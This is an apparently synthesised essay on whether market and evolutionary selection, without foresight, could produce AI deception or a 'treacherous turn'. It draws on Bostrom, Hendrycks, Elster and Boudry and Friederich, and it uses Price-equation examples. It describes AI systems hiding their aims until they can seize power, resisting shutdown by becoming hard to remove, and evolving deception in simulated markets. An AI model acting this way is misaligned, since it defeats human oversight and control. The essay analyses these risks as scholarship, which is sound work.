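# Selection without foresight: can competitive pressure produce deception or a treacherous turn?

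## The argument and the catastrophe stories it answers

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future. In one, an AI system has aims of its own, hides them for as long as humans could stop it, and strikes once they no longer can. In the other, companies, governments and armies compete and keep whatever works best. After enough rounds of this, what works best no longer leaves humans in charge, even though no system planned anything.

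The argument examined here is roughly that competition cannot produce a hidden intention, years of patience or a well-timed strike, because it keeps or drops things according to how well they do now. The argument does not show that a catastrophe without a schemer would come slowly and in plain sight, with time to put it right. That claim needs its own support, and it is easy to assume without noticing.

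Selection is the process by which variants that do better now become more common, whatever the reason they do better. Biologists apply the word to organisms, but it also fits software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts the training of AI models as a selection pressure, since gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model step by step towards a better score. It also describes a second pressure, which may become more important, in which developers and users replace systems that perform badly after release. This is an example of competitive selection, in which firms, products, practices and AI systems spread or disappear in markets and institutions according to their success. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants are kept and copied, such as a customer, a developer, a regulator or a natural environment.

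### The treacherous turn

The best-known story of a scheming AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines decades in which automation gets safer as it gets smarter. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents, military robots cause less collateral damage, and the people who predicted disaster look foolish. Researchers then build an AI that can improve itself and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. When they release it, human control ends. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak so that it can strike once humans can no longer stop it.

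Nobody in the story has been careless with the data. The safety record is good and the test results are genuine, but they come from a weak system, and the researchers treat them as results about a strong one.

A turn of this kind has four requirements:

- The system has an aim that its overseers would object to, and it keeps that aim out of its behaviour.
- It waits. Whatever it could grab early, it leaves alone, because its overseers would respond by shutting it down.
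- Where many systems share the power, they coordinate. Bostrom's story has one AI in one laboratory. With thousands of copies or rival products at work, a single early defector mostly serves as a warning to everybody else.
- It recognises the decisive moment. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), ties that moment to two abilities: taking what one wants by force, and resisting attempts by one's operators to shut one down or change one's goals.

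All of this makes sense for a system with foresight, meaning one that can represent a future result and choose an action now because of it. A planning agent models the future and picks actions by their expected results, so it can work out that waiting will lead to a better result.

Bostrom warned against reading his model too narrowly, and of his variations on it, some need more foresight than the original story and others less. In one, an AI is indifferent to its own survival because it expects the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers draw a false lesson from the failure and trust the next design more. This takes even more foresight than the original story, because the benefit comes after the system is gone.

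Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by giving good service. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It had nothing to hide before then, and if it is already too strong to stop, it never needs to hide anything. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn, but it falls outside the strict definition because the AI never behaved well in order to strike later. An argument against the strict version therefore doesn't rule out this case.

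### Catastrophe without a schemer

Several writers have tried to describe other ways AI could go badly wrong. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He describes a society that keeps getting better at hitting measurable targets while losing what the targets were meant to represent. He also warns of influence-seeking systems, whose behaviour tends to increase their own power or resources.

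In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Firms that automate their decisions outcompete those that do not, until the web runs without human workers and uses up resources that humans need to live.

Dan Hendrycks argues in a 2023 paper that natural selection will operate on AI systems. He expects that corporations and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, and that those agents will be deceptive and power-seeking. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute the paper in *The Selfish Machine*.

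Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that once a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, it has little incentive to keep representing those citizens.

These accounts differ in how much planning they assume. Christiano's influence-seeking systems understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to specific goals, so they already have much in common with Bostrom's machine. In Critch's account, the driving force is competitive pressure to produce, and he declines to treat that process as an agent because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it would help. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom denied that even a corporation is integrated enough to count as an intellect, and a market of thousands of corporations seems even less likely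 to qualify. In the purest version of the competition story, then, no agent holds the hidden aim. Could selection still produce the behaviour of a schemer?

### The argument in four steps

The argument that it could not goes as follows.

1. Selection acts only on expressed differences between variants.
2. A future payoff is not an expressed difference.
3. Each requirement of a treacherous turn (hiding an aim, waiting, coordinating, recognising the decisive moment) depends on a future payoff.
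4. So selection alone cannot produce a treacherous turn.

Suppose a company tries out two customer-service systems. One would keep helping customers indefinitely, and the other would betray them in ten years. As long as both answer calls equally well, the company has no reason to renew one contract rather than the other. The betrayal may be very profitable when it happens, but that profit doesn't affect this year's results. If the treacherous system also spends some effort on concealment, it performs slightly worse this year, which gives the honest system an advantage.

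Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark about breeders that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". For human selectors, this is very nearly premise 1. A buyer who cannot tell an honest system from a treacherous one cannot favour the treacherous one, but cannot weed it out either.

Premise 2 rests on a common idea in the philosophy of biology, that natural selection has no foresight. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death* that selection cannot favor a trait that is harmful now because it will be useful later. They discuss feathers, which on the standard account spread because they kept animals warm and were only later used for flight. Their later usefulness for flight did not help the first feathered animals.

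The feathers also show a weakness in premise 3. "Depends on a future payoff" could mean that a trait is useful to a traitor only because of the later strike, or that the trait could not come about any other way. The premise is plausible on the first, weaker reading and doubtful on the second. An AI product that never volunteers anything about its own aims might spread because customers like its apparent modesty, and the same reticence might later help it in a takeover. The premises therefore support the claim that selection cannot build a treacherous turn *for the sake of* the strike, but they do not yet rule out that the ingredients arise for other reasons and happen to fit together.

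The argument also does not apply to deception that brings an immediate benefit. Functional deception is a trait that misleads others and spreads because it misleads them, with no intention behind it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) contains a simple model of how this could happen. Each program has two coordinates, (c, d), where c describes the underlying AI system and d its deception strategy. The two coordinates evolve independently, and a program's fitness is the sum of their separate contributions. If deceiving evaluators helps a program to reproduce, selection for total fitness increases both capability and deception, without requiring any foresight.

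*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports something similar from a simulated bidding contest, with 50 scenarios and six agents based on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). As the agents competed and revised their strategies, they gradually became deceptive. This is weaker evidence about selection without foresight, because the agents reflected on past rounds before changing their strategies, and that reflection may well include some planning. The four steps, if they work, exclude only deception whose sole reward lies in the future, so they leave open whether competition can produce other kinds.

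### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the four-step argument come from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, from expressed differences to the treacherous turn.

The nearest classic statement of the argument is in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984), by the social theorist Jon Elster. He pictures natural selection as a machine that accepts or rejects each mutation according to its effect on reproduction. He writes that such a machine is "incapable of waiting and of using indirect strategies". Waiting means rejecting a favourable change in order to accept an even better one later, and an indirect strategy means accepting an unfavourable change because it makes a very favourable one possible. A treacherous turn involves both, since the traitor forgoes early gains and accepts any disadvantages of its good behaviour.

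Elster applied the point to institutions, which brings it much closer to markets and AI. He criticized Marxist writers who, when the state acted against capitalists' short-term interests, explained that it was protecting their long-term interests. Elster replied that if the state survives only through its effects on the capitalist class, the bad short-term effects should make it disappear or change before the good long-term ones arrive. Only intentional actors can accept a loss now in order to gain later. He concluded that the Marxist explanation implies a conspiracy theory, with no evidence that the conspirators exist. The same objection would apply to anyone who attributes a patient, concealed seizure of power to "the market" but cannot name a planner inside it.

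Elster himself gives two reasons to qualify the argument. First, he thinks that the human ability to wait and to use indirect strategies must ultimately have come from natural selection, so selection can apparently produce things that plan even though it cannot plan itself. The conclusion of the four-step argument therefore depends heavily on the word "alone". Second, he allows that in a changing environment selection sometimes reaches, by luck, a result that it could not otherwise have reached, so his claim is only about what one may presume in general.

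On AI in particular, Boudry and Friederich come closest. They argue that AI systems resemble domesticated animals, whose breeding humans control, and consider an AI that works out how humans choose among systems and fakes docility to be selected. They answer that an AI that fakes docility for its own ends must already be somewhat selfish, so the story assumes the trait that selection was supposed to explain. They add that for the process to count as Darwinian, the deception must continue through many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, while the designers fail at every stage to select against the trend. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

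Boudry and Friederich's reply supports a similar conclusion to Elster's, but for different reasons. Elster's argument would hold even if nobody were watching. Theirs requires designers to watch and respond effectively, and this assumption about people could be false even if everything Elster wrote about selection is true. They also set aside any catastrophe in which deception appears without a gradual build-up, because natural selection would not be the cause. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, though they acknowledge it would be small comfort to the victims.

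### Gradual, visible, correctable

Suppose the four steps succeed. It is tempting to keep going. If nothing hides, people will see the harm. If nothing waits, the harm will arrive in small instalments, each as soon as it pays. And if nothing times a decisive blow, there will always be another chance to put things right. On this reasoning a selection-driven catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control that competitive selection brings about with no agent having planned it, has to satisfy three descriptions:

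- It is gradual: control drains away over a long period, with no sudden break.
- It is visible: people recognise the harm while it is building up.
- It is correctable: people who recognise the harm can still reverse it.

The four-step argument entails none of these. It concerns the cause of a catastrophe, and in particular whether a certain kind of cause requires a planner. How fast control is lost depends on how tightly the parts of an economy are connected, so a loss that nobody planned can still be fast. Whether people notice depends on what they measure and whom they believe, and whether they can reverse it depends on what they have come to rely on by then.

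The descriptions also differ in how quickly things go wrong and how well people recognise it. In one of Christiano's stories, the change is gradual throughout and still hard to see. People really do get richer for a while, thoughtful observers disagree about whether things are going well, and a consensus that they have gone wrong may never form. In his story about influence-seeking systems, he expects a general understanding of the danger, though not of its size, followed by a rapid cascade of failures set off by a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. In the slow version of Critch's production web, the change is also gradual, but humans end up collectively certain that the companies are working against their survival. By then the facilities are too well defended, and too entangled with basic needs, for anyone to stop them.

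These stories are invented, and they are weak evidence about what will happen. But one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what *must* happen. The weaker claim that a selection-driven catastrophe would *probably* be slow, obvious and reversible is easier to defend, but it is a claim about real markets and institutions, and no premise about selection will establish it.

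## How selection works and why it cannot count a future payoff

The first two steps of the argument hold that selection acts only on expressed differences, and that a future payoff isn't one. To judge them, we need to know what selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
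- Differential success: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful themselves.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection, but he also offers two new formulations.

The conditions are general enough that people can apply the idea of selection to software and companies. They don't require genes, and Lewontin says the inheritance could be cultural. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes more common.

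Lewontin also describes an experiment that illustrates selection on a latent trait, meaning a disposition that a variant carries but has not yet expressed. Biologists let strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and found a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so selection does not favor the mutant then, even if its resistance will be useful later. Once the inhibitor is added, a mutant that makes up a tenth of the mixture would grow to over 99% of it in about 41 minutes at those rates.

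### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to write down any change in a population's average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the trait, measured as a number for each individual, and z̄ is its average across the population. Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round.
- w is an individual's success, meaning how many copies of it exist at the end of the round (including itself, if it survives). w̄ is the average success.
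- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between an individual and its own copies.
- E takes the average over the population, so E(wΔz) averages these copying differences and gives more weight to individuals that leave more copies.

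To derive the equation, suppose variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population. After one round its share is qᵢwᵢ/w̄, and its copies have the trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)/w̄ over all variants. If we subtract the old average z̄, the part with zᵢ becomes E(wz)/w̄ − z̄, which equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. The part with Δzᵢ is the second term.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. (He measures success relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out.) He stresses that the equation is an identity and doesn't predict anything by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. We can't use it alone to predict what will happen in a market for AI systems. But it accounts for every change in the average, so we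 can use it to check where a future payoff might enter the equation.

A future payoff can't enter through the first term, where the only measure of success is w, the number of copies that exist at the end of the current round. A profit that arrives in round 100 adds nothing to w in round 1.

The second term, by contrast, can reflect an expected future event, because Gardner puts no restriction on how copies may differ from their parents. If an engineer expects some event ten years from now and edits this year's copies to prepare for it, the engineer's foresight has changed the population through Δz.

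We also have to decide how long a round is. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines fitness as the number of offspring at some later time, t + Δt, and the mathematics doesn't fix Δt. In a market, Δt is the evaluation window, the period over which results are added up before a variant is kept or dropped. If a company judges its products on three years of profits, profits in the third year still affect which products it keeps. So a long window includes some delayed rewards, but none that arrive after it ends.

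### A hidden betrayal over 100 rounds

Suppose that 10% of the customer-service systems on the market would betray their customers if a certain opportunity arose, and that it hasn't arisen yet. Let z be 1 for these systems and 0 for the rest, so z̄ is their share. Copying is perfect, so the second term is zero.

First, suppose that carrying the disposition reduces success by 2%, perhaps because concealment takes effort. A carrier then leaves 0.98 copies for every copy an ordinary system leaves. The average success is 0.998, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.02) = −0.0018. After one round, the carriers' share falls from 10% to about 9.82%.

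Over many rounds it's easier to follow the odds, the ratio of carriers to everyone else. They start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 0.98. After 100 rounds they have shrunk to about 13% of their original value, which leaves the carriers with about 1.5% of the market. If the disposition has no effect on performance, the multiplier is 1 and the expected share stays the same. If carriers do 2% better overall for an unrelated reason, such as answering calls faster, the odds grow by a factor of 1.02 a round.

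| Effect on success now | Start | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2% | 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| No effect | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gains 2% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 85% |

This calculation does not include the value of the betrayal, so the table would be the same whether the betrayal were worth a dollar or the whole world economy. Selection can spread a trait only because of the advantage it gives now, whatever the trait will do later.

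The first row is only partly reassuring, because a trait that selection doesn't favour can still persist. At 1.5%, about fifteen of a thousand systems in service would still be carriers after 100 rounds. Copying may also be imperfect. If one in every thousand ordinary copies turns into a carrier each round, the carriers' share settles at 5%, even though selection works against them in every round.

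The third row has some experimental support. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each bankrupt agent was replaced with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's. Nobody told the agents how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory or feedback, which rules out scheming fairly thoroughly.

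In one market, agents paid a heavy fine for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid no fine for wrong answers but were charged for every token (roughly, every word fragment) they wrote. Token use fell by about half, and by the end prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Selection for brevity also lowered accuracy, from 37% to 10%, because agents that write less calculate less carefully.

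In the Price equation, the covariance between success and accuracy was negative, which was enough for selection to lower accuracy. The equation doesn't require the trait to *cause* the success, so selection could also favor a disposition to betray if it happened to correlate with something customers pay for. The experiment doesn't show that such a correlation exists. It used a single model and a very simple task, the researchers chose a correlation they already knew about, and anyone who checked the answers would have noticed the problem at once.

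### Elster's machine

Elster argues for the same limit without an equation. He claims that selection can neither wait nor use indirect strategies, and he bases this on an example with three forms of a protein. B is better than A, and C is better than B. Mutation can turn A into B or C, but it can't turn B into C. If B appears first, it spreads, and the population is stuck with it. A planner would have rejected B and waited for C.

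In Elster's example of the indirect strategy, B is worse than A, C is better than A, and the only route from A to C goes through B. A planner would accept the loss at B to reach C, but selection eliminates B when it appears, so C is never reached. Elster compares the process to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards, which takes you to the top of whichever hill you started on.

People do both of these things all the time. An investor gives up consumption now to consume more later. A patent slows the spread of an invention so that there will be more inventions to spread. Elster thinks biology has nothing like this. He writes that no biologist had ever considered the idea of a generation having fewer offspring than it could for the sake of more grandchildren.

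Elster acknowledges that his argument depends on some simplifications. He assumes that mutations are small and random with respect to what the organism needs. He compares mutations to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, he says, but there is no way to get more of the particular ones that correct the author's factual errors. He also leaves out chance changes in how common a trait is.

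The first two assumptions look doubtful for AI. An engineer who sees that C is better can often build it without asking whether a small change to B would lead there. This avoids the trap but hardly refutes Elster, because it depends on the engineer's foresight. His decision to ignore chance matters more here, since chance involves no foresight.

### What chance and past experience can do

Biologists call chance changes of this kind drift. In the second row of the table, the expected share stays at 10%, but the actual share in any one market rises and falls by chance. If the market runs long enough with no new variants, the trait either disappears or takes over completely, and it has a 10% chance of taking over.

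Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Each of the twenty founding agents began with 5% of the population. After 25 rounds, the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% of it on average, through luck alone.

Drift matters most in small populations. In the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual is copied and one dies at each step, a trait that starts at 10% of the population and reduces fitness by 2% has about an 8% chance of taking over a population of twenty, slightly below the 10% chance it would have if it had no effect on fitness. In a population of a thousand, its chance is about one in ninety million.

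According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, but most of them derive from a few foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other developers adapt. For a trait that comes from the foundation model, the relevant population size may be closer to a handful than to three million. In that case, a small disadvantage would offer very little protection against the trait spreading.

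Still, drift is just as likely to spread a harmless trait as a dangerous one, and it is unlikely to spread several particular traits together. If the four requirements of a treacherous turn each depended on a separate neutral trait that started in 10% of the population and drifted independently, the chance that all four would spread to the whole population would be one in ten thousand.

Bet-hedging is a more interesting exception because it looks like preparation. For example, a bold type might grow by 10% in a normal round and lose half its numbers in a bad one, while a cautious type grows by 5% and loses a tenth. If one round in ten is bad, the bold type has higher average growth, at 4% a round against 3.5%. But growth compounds, so after ten rounds, one of them bad, the bold type has multiplied by about 1.18 and the cautious type by about 1.40. Selection in a changing environment favours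 compound growth, so the cautious type wins even though it does worse in nine rounds out of ten.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies this to AI in a mathematical model. Aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves humans, may slow an AI's replication in normal times, but after a shock humans first restore the AIs that served them. If this advantage is large enough, selection favours some degree of alignment as insurance. The insurance works less well with more leakage, meaning human help that also reaches the AIs that looked after themselves.

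Bet-hedging prepares a type for the future only if the future resembles the past. The cautious type wins because bad rounds keep coming and keep hitting the bold type. If the first bad round comes after nine good ones, the cautious type will by then have fallen to about two-thirds of the bold type's numbers, with selection working against it in every round. A seizure of power that has never happened before is like that first bad round, because nothing has yet survived by being ready for one.

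*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* adds a different qualification. It models programs that design their own successors. In this model, long-run success depends on the "lineage exponent", roughly the compound growth rate of all of a program's descendants. A program that is less fit than its rivals now can win in the end if it designs better successors. This is very close to the trade of offspring for grandchildren that Elster thought nobody had considered.

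Selection here still acts only on current fitness, so two equally fit programs do equally well in any given round, however different their descendants will be. The better lineage wins later, once those descendants exist and start to outperform the others, and it has to survive until then. In the model, a lineage can shrink to an arbitrarily small fraction of the population and still recover, but in a real market, companies usually discontinue a product whose share is dwindling.

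The most ambitious challenge is Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry's *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). The paper argues that evolution does, in an important sense, learn from the past, whereas Elster says in a footnote that it never learns from past mistakes. Selection changes organisms and also how their development responds to mutation. If two features have repeatedly been useful together, development can evolve so that a single mutation tends to change both. New variants are then more likely to be combinations that resemble what worked before than if they were a blind sample of everything possible, and some of these may suit conditions that the population has never encountered. A neural network generalises in a similar way when it handles an example that was not in its training data.

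The comparison with learning has some mathematical support. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information. It notes that many authors have found formal connections between selection and both learning algorithms and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but that unifying these subjects more deeply remains an open problem.

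If Watson and Szathmáry are right, Elster's picture of random misprints understates what selection can reach. But generalisation works only to the extent that new conditions share structure with old ones, and its information comes entirely from the past. An evolved tendency to grab unguarded resources might well extend to a new kind of resource. An evolved system is unlikely, however, to pass up every unguarded resource for ten years in order to take them all at once, unless something in the past rewarded that sort of patience or the system can plan for itself.

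### How well the model fits firms

The examples so far have treated competition in a market like selection among microbes in a test tube. Economists have argued about how far this is legitimate since at least 1950, when Armen Alchian published *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian argued that firms often can't maximise profit because they don't know enough about the future to work out how. The firms that make money survive anyway and the others close, whether the survivors were clever or lucky. An economist can therefore predict something about which practices will be common without assuming that anyone chose them for good reasons. The arithmetic agents are almost a laboratory version of this, because they had no information about what they were being paid for.

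Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea at length in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm's routines (its usual ways of setting prices, hiring people or doing research) play the role of genes. Profitable firms expand, so their routines govern a larger share of the industry. Firms with disappointing results search for new routines.

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here to some extent, but heredity is the weakest. A growing firm doesn't have offspring. Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, and they class growth without clear reproduction as a marginal case. Firms also copy their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and they argue that this weakens selection.

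I think imitation is less of a problem than this suggests, if we count practices instead of firms. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the Price equation covers any form of transmission, including learning and culture. Poor copying is a more serious problem. Suppose a routine makes a firm 2% more successful, but 3% of the copies lose whatever made it work. While the routine is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 1.02 × 0.97, or 0.989, so it declines even though it helps the firms that have it.

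*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that related models resemble one another more than random pairs do. But two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. This would be odd if the changes were small and random, but makes sense if developers all push their copies in the same direction. The changes did have clear trends, for example towards English-only models and shorter documentation. In the Price equation, such consistent changes during copying would be a large second term.

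However, the study compared the models' descriptions and documentation, not their behaviour, so it doesn't show how faithfully a hidden disposition passes from parent to copy. That probably depends a great deal on how the copying happens. A firm that imitates a rival's routine copies what it can see and what it believes made the rival successful, so it may well miss a latent trait. But copying a model's file reproduces everything in it, including traits nobody has noticed. For latent traits, AI systems may therefore fit the biological model better than business routines do.

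The biggest mismatch between markets and the model is that firms plan. An investor in a market can fund ten years of losses in the hope of a monopoly, which Elster's machine can't do. Elster also doubted that societies have any general mechanism that corresponds to natural selection, so his argument is hard to use as evidence that competition can't produce a long-term plot. If a market is only partly a process of selection, his limit on selection only partly applies to it. The rest of the outcome depends on what the people who build, fund and buy these systems can foresee, and on what they want.

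## Human selectors with foresight: domesticated and feral AI

People choose which AI systems to build, sell and buy, and people can look ahead. A developer who notices that each new model is slightly more deceptive than the last can change the training before the next one. If competitive selection works through decisions like this, it involves foresight, which Elster's machine lacks. That could make a selection-driven catastrophe less likely, since somebody may foresee it. How much less likely depends on what the selectors can detect and what they want.

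### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks doubts that human choices will make enough difference. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He argues that selection will operate on AI systems because they will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because an army and an advertising agency want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers customise existing models and imitate their rivals. And some systems will spread further than others, as some products always do.

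The step from selection to selfishness needs more argument. Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended goals along with some rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the legal options of the first, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. Companies that refuse to use such agents then fall behind companies that do.

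He applies similar reasoning to self-preservation. A company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that is so embedded in its operations that removing it would be disruptive. Systems that are hard to remove therefore stay around longer, even if nobody wants them to be hard to remove.

Hendrycks also thinks this has already started. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its decisions are far harder to explain. He thinks competition led the field to give up transparency for performance. He expects that even if some developers hold back, others will build less altruistic systems, and those systems will win.

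His definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach because it covers any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense, as spreadsheet software was. The argument about rule-breaking is more worrying, but it assumes that the agents usually go unpunished. If companies went bankrupt whenever their agents broke the law, selection would favour law-abiding agents. The argument therefore depends on how human selectors such as courts, customers and regulators behave.

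### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this dependence. They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding, they argue, satisfies the same conditions and has produced many meek, obedient animals. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He starts from a minimal definition that includes dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent does the choosing. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect *whether* selection takes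 place, but they think it is crucial to *which traits* selection favours.

Domesticated AI is AI whose copying humans control, and feral AI copies itself without human control. Biologists commonly classify animals the same way, by whether humans control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people decided which AI models to develop and release, and GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expected developers to weed out models that seemed deceitful or power-hungry.

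This also bears on Hendrycks's claim that AI could evolve extremely fast, with many generations passing in minutes. If people have to approve each new generation, AI can evolve only as fast as they approve, though it could evolve much faster once they hand the approvals over to machines.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich say that in domesticated evolution everything depends on what the breeders want.

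What breeders are thinking about also matters. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and the breed changes as a side effect. Boudry and Friederich mention the distinction but could have developed it further, because much of what happens in markets looks like unconscious selection. A hospital that buys a scheduling system may think very carefully about next year's waiting times, but it probably has no view about what AI systems in general should be like in twenty years, and it couldn't do much about that alone. Even if every buyer has foresight about its own purchase, there may be nobody with foresight about the whole population of AI systems.

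### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written widely on AI, raises a different objection to the evolutionary argument. He argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) and training procedures, not on whole systems that compete to survive.

Animals fear death because they descend from animals that avoided dying before they reproduced. Nothing similar happens when gradient descent adjusts a language model, because staying alive doesn't improve the model's score. Developers then reuse in the next model whatever worked in the last one, such as a way of preparing data, which can spread through the whole industry without any model having resisted being switched off.

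Drexler's point is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default, but it doesn't cover the pressure that begins after release, when customers keep or drop whole products. A product succeeds at that stage by being kept, so one that customers find hard to remove has an advantage even if it never reproduces. If developers then reuse its training procedure because it sold well, they may spread the trait without knowing it. Drexler's point therefore weakens the analogy with animals more than it weakens Hendrycks's example of a system that is painful to switch off.

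*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates these processes more finely. It reserves the word "Darwinian" for selection among existing models or agents. It calls learned improvements that later models inherit "Lamarckian", after the pre-Darwinian idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. It also has a category for agents that decide where to search for improvements. Only the Darwinian process neatly fits the arguments about blind selection, and real AI development mixes all three.

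### Aviation and nuclear power

Markets often produce results that no participant intended, so Boudry and Friederich ask whether competition might breed dangerous AI even if no breeder wants it. They look at how competition affected two earlier technologies.

Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for customers. Engineers learned more physics, and regulators set standards. Passengers also cared strongly about safety, which gave companies a reason to investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records. Neglecting safety could be very expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

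Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Some analysts now complain that the safety rules are excessive and have held the industry back.

These examples refute the claim that competition must make a technology more dangerous, but two successes are too few to show how often it does. They also worked in different ways. An airline passenger has a strong personal interest in the safety of the plane, but an electricity customer gets the same power from a safe reactor as from an unsafe one. The nuclear example is therefore better evidence that governments can change what a market selects than that markets will produce safety on their own.

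Both industries also learned a lot from accidents. A plane crash is obvious, investigators can usually trace it to a cause, and the aviation industry survives to improve. Selectors would learn much less from a harm that was hard to trace, and could learn nothing useful from one that was permanent.

Boudry and Friederich point out two further reasons AI may be harder to regulate. One is that it has many uses. Nuclear safety rules can focus on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant that leads to a meltdown. Advanced AI could cause harm through engineered weapons, concentrated political power, rogue systems that seize computing resources, or something nobody has thought of. They grant that this variety makes AI hard to make safe, but see no reason why it would favour selfishness. A system with many uses faces many tests, and people with some foresight set all of them.

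That answer seems right about selfishness as a general instinct, but it is less convincing about products that are hard to remove. Being hard to remove could help a product survive in almost every market, whatever else its customers test for.

The other difference is that engineers understand reactors and aircraft well but often can't explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders shaped crops and livestock long before anyone knew about DNA, and even now some plant breeders irradiate seeds and see what grows. AI developers may be returning to this older kind of engineering, which involves more trial and error, but people still do the selecting.

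Boudry and Friederich themselves bring up cases in which bred potatoes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The breeders had foresight and wanted edible potatoes, but they got poisonous ones because they could not see the gene.

### The 2026 exchange in *PNAS*

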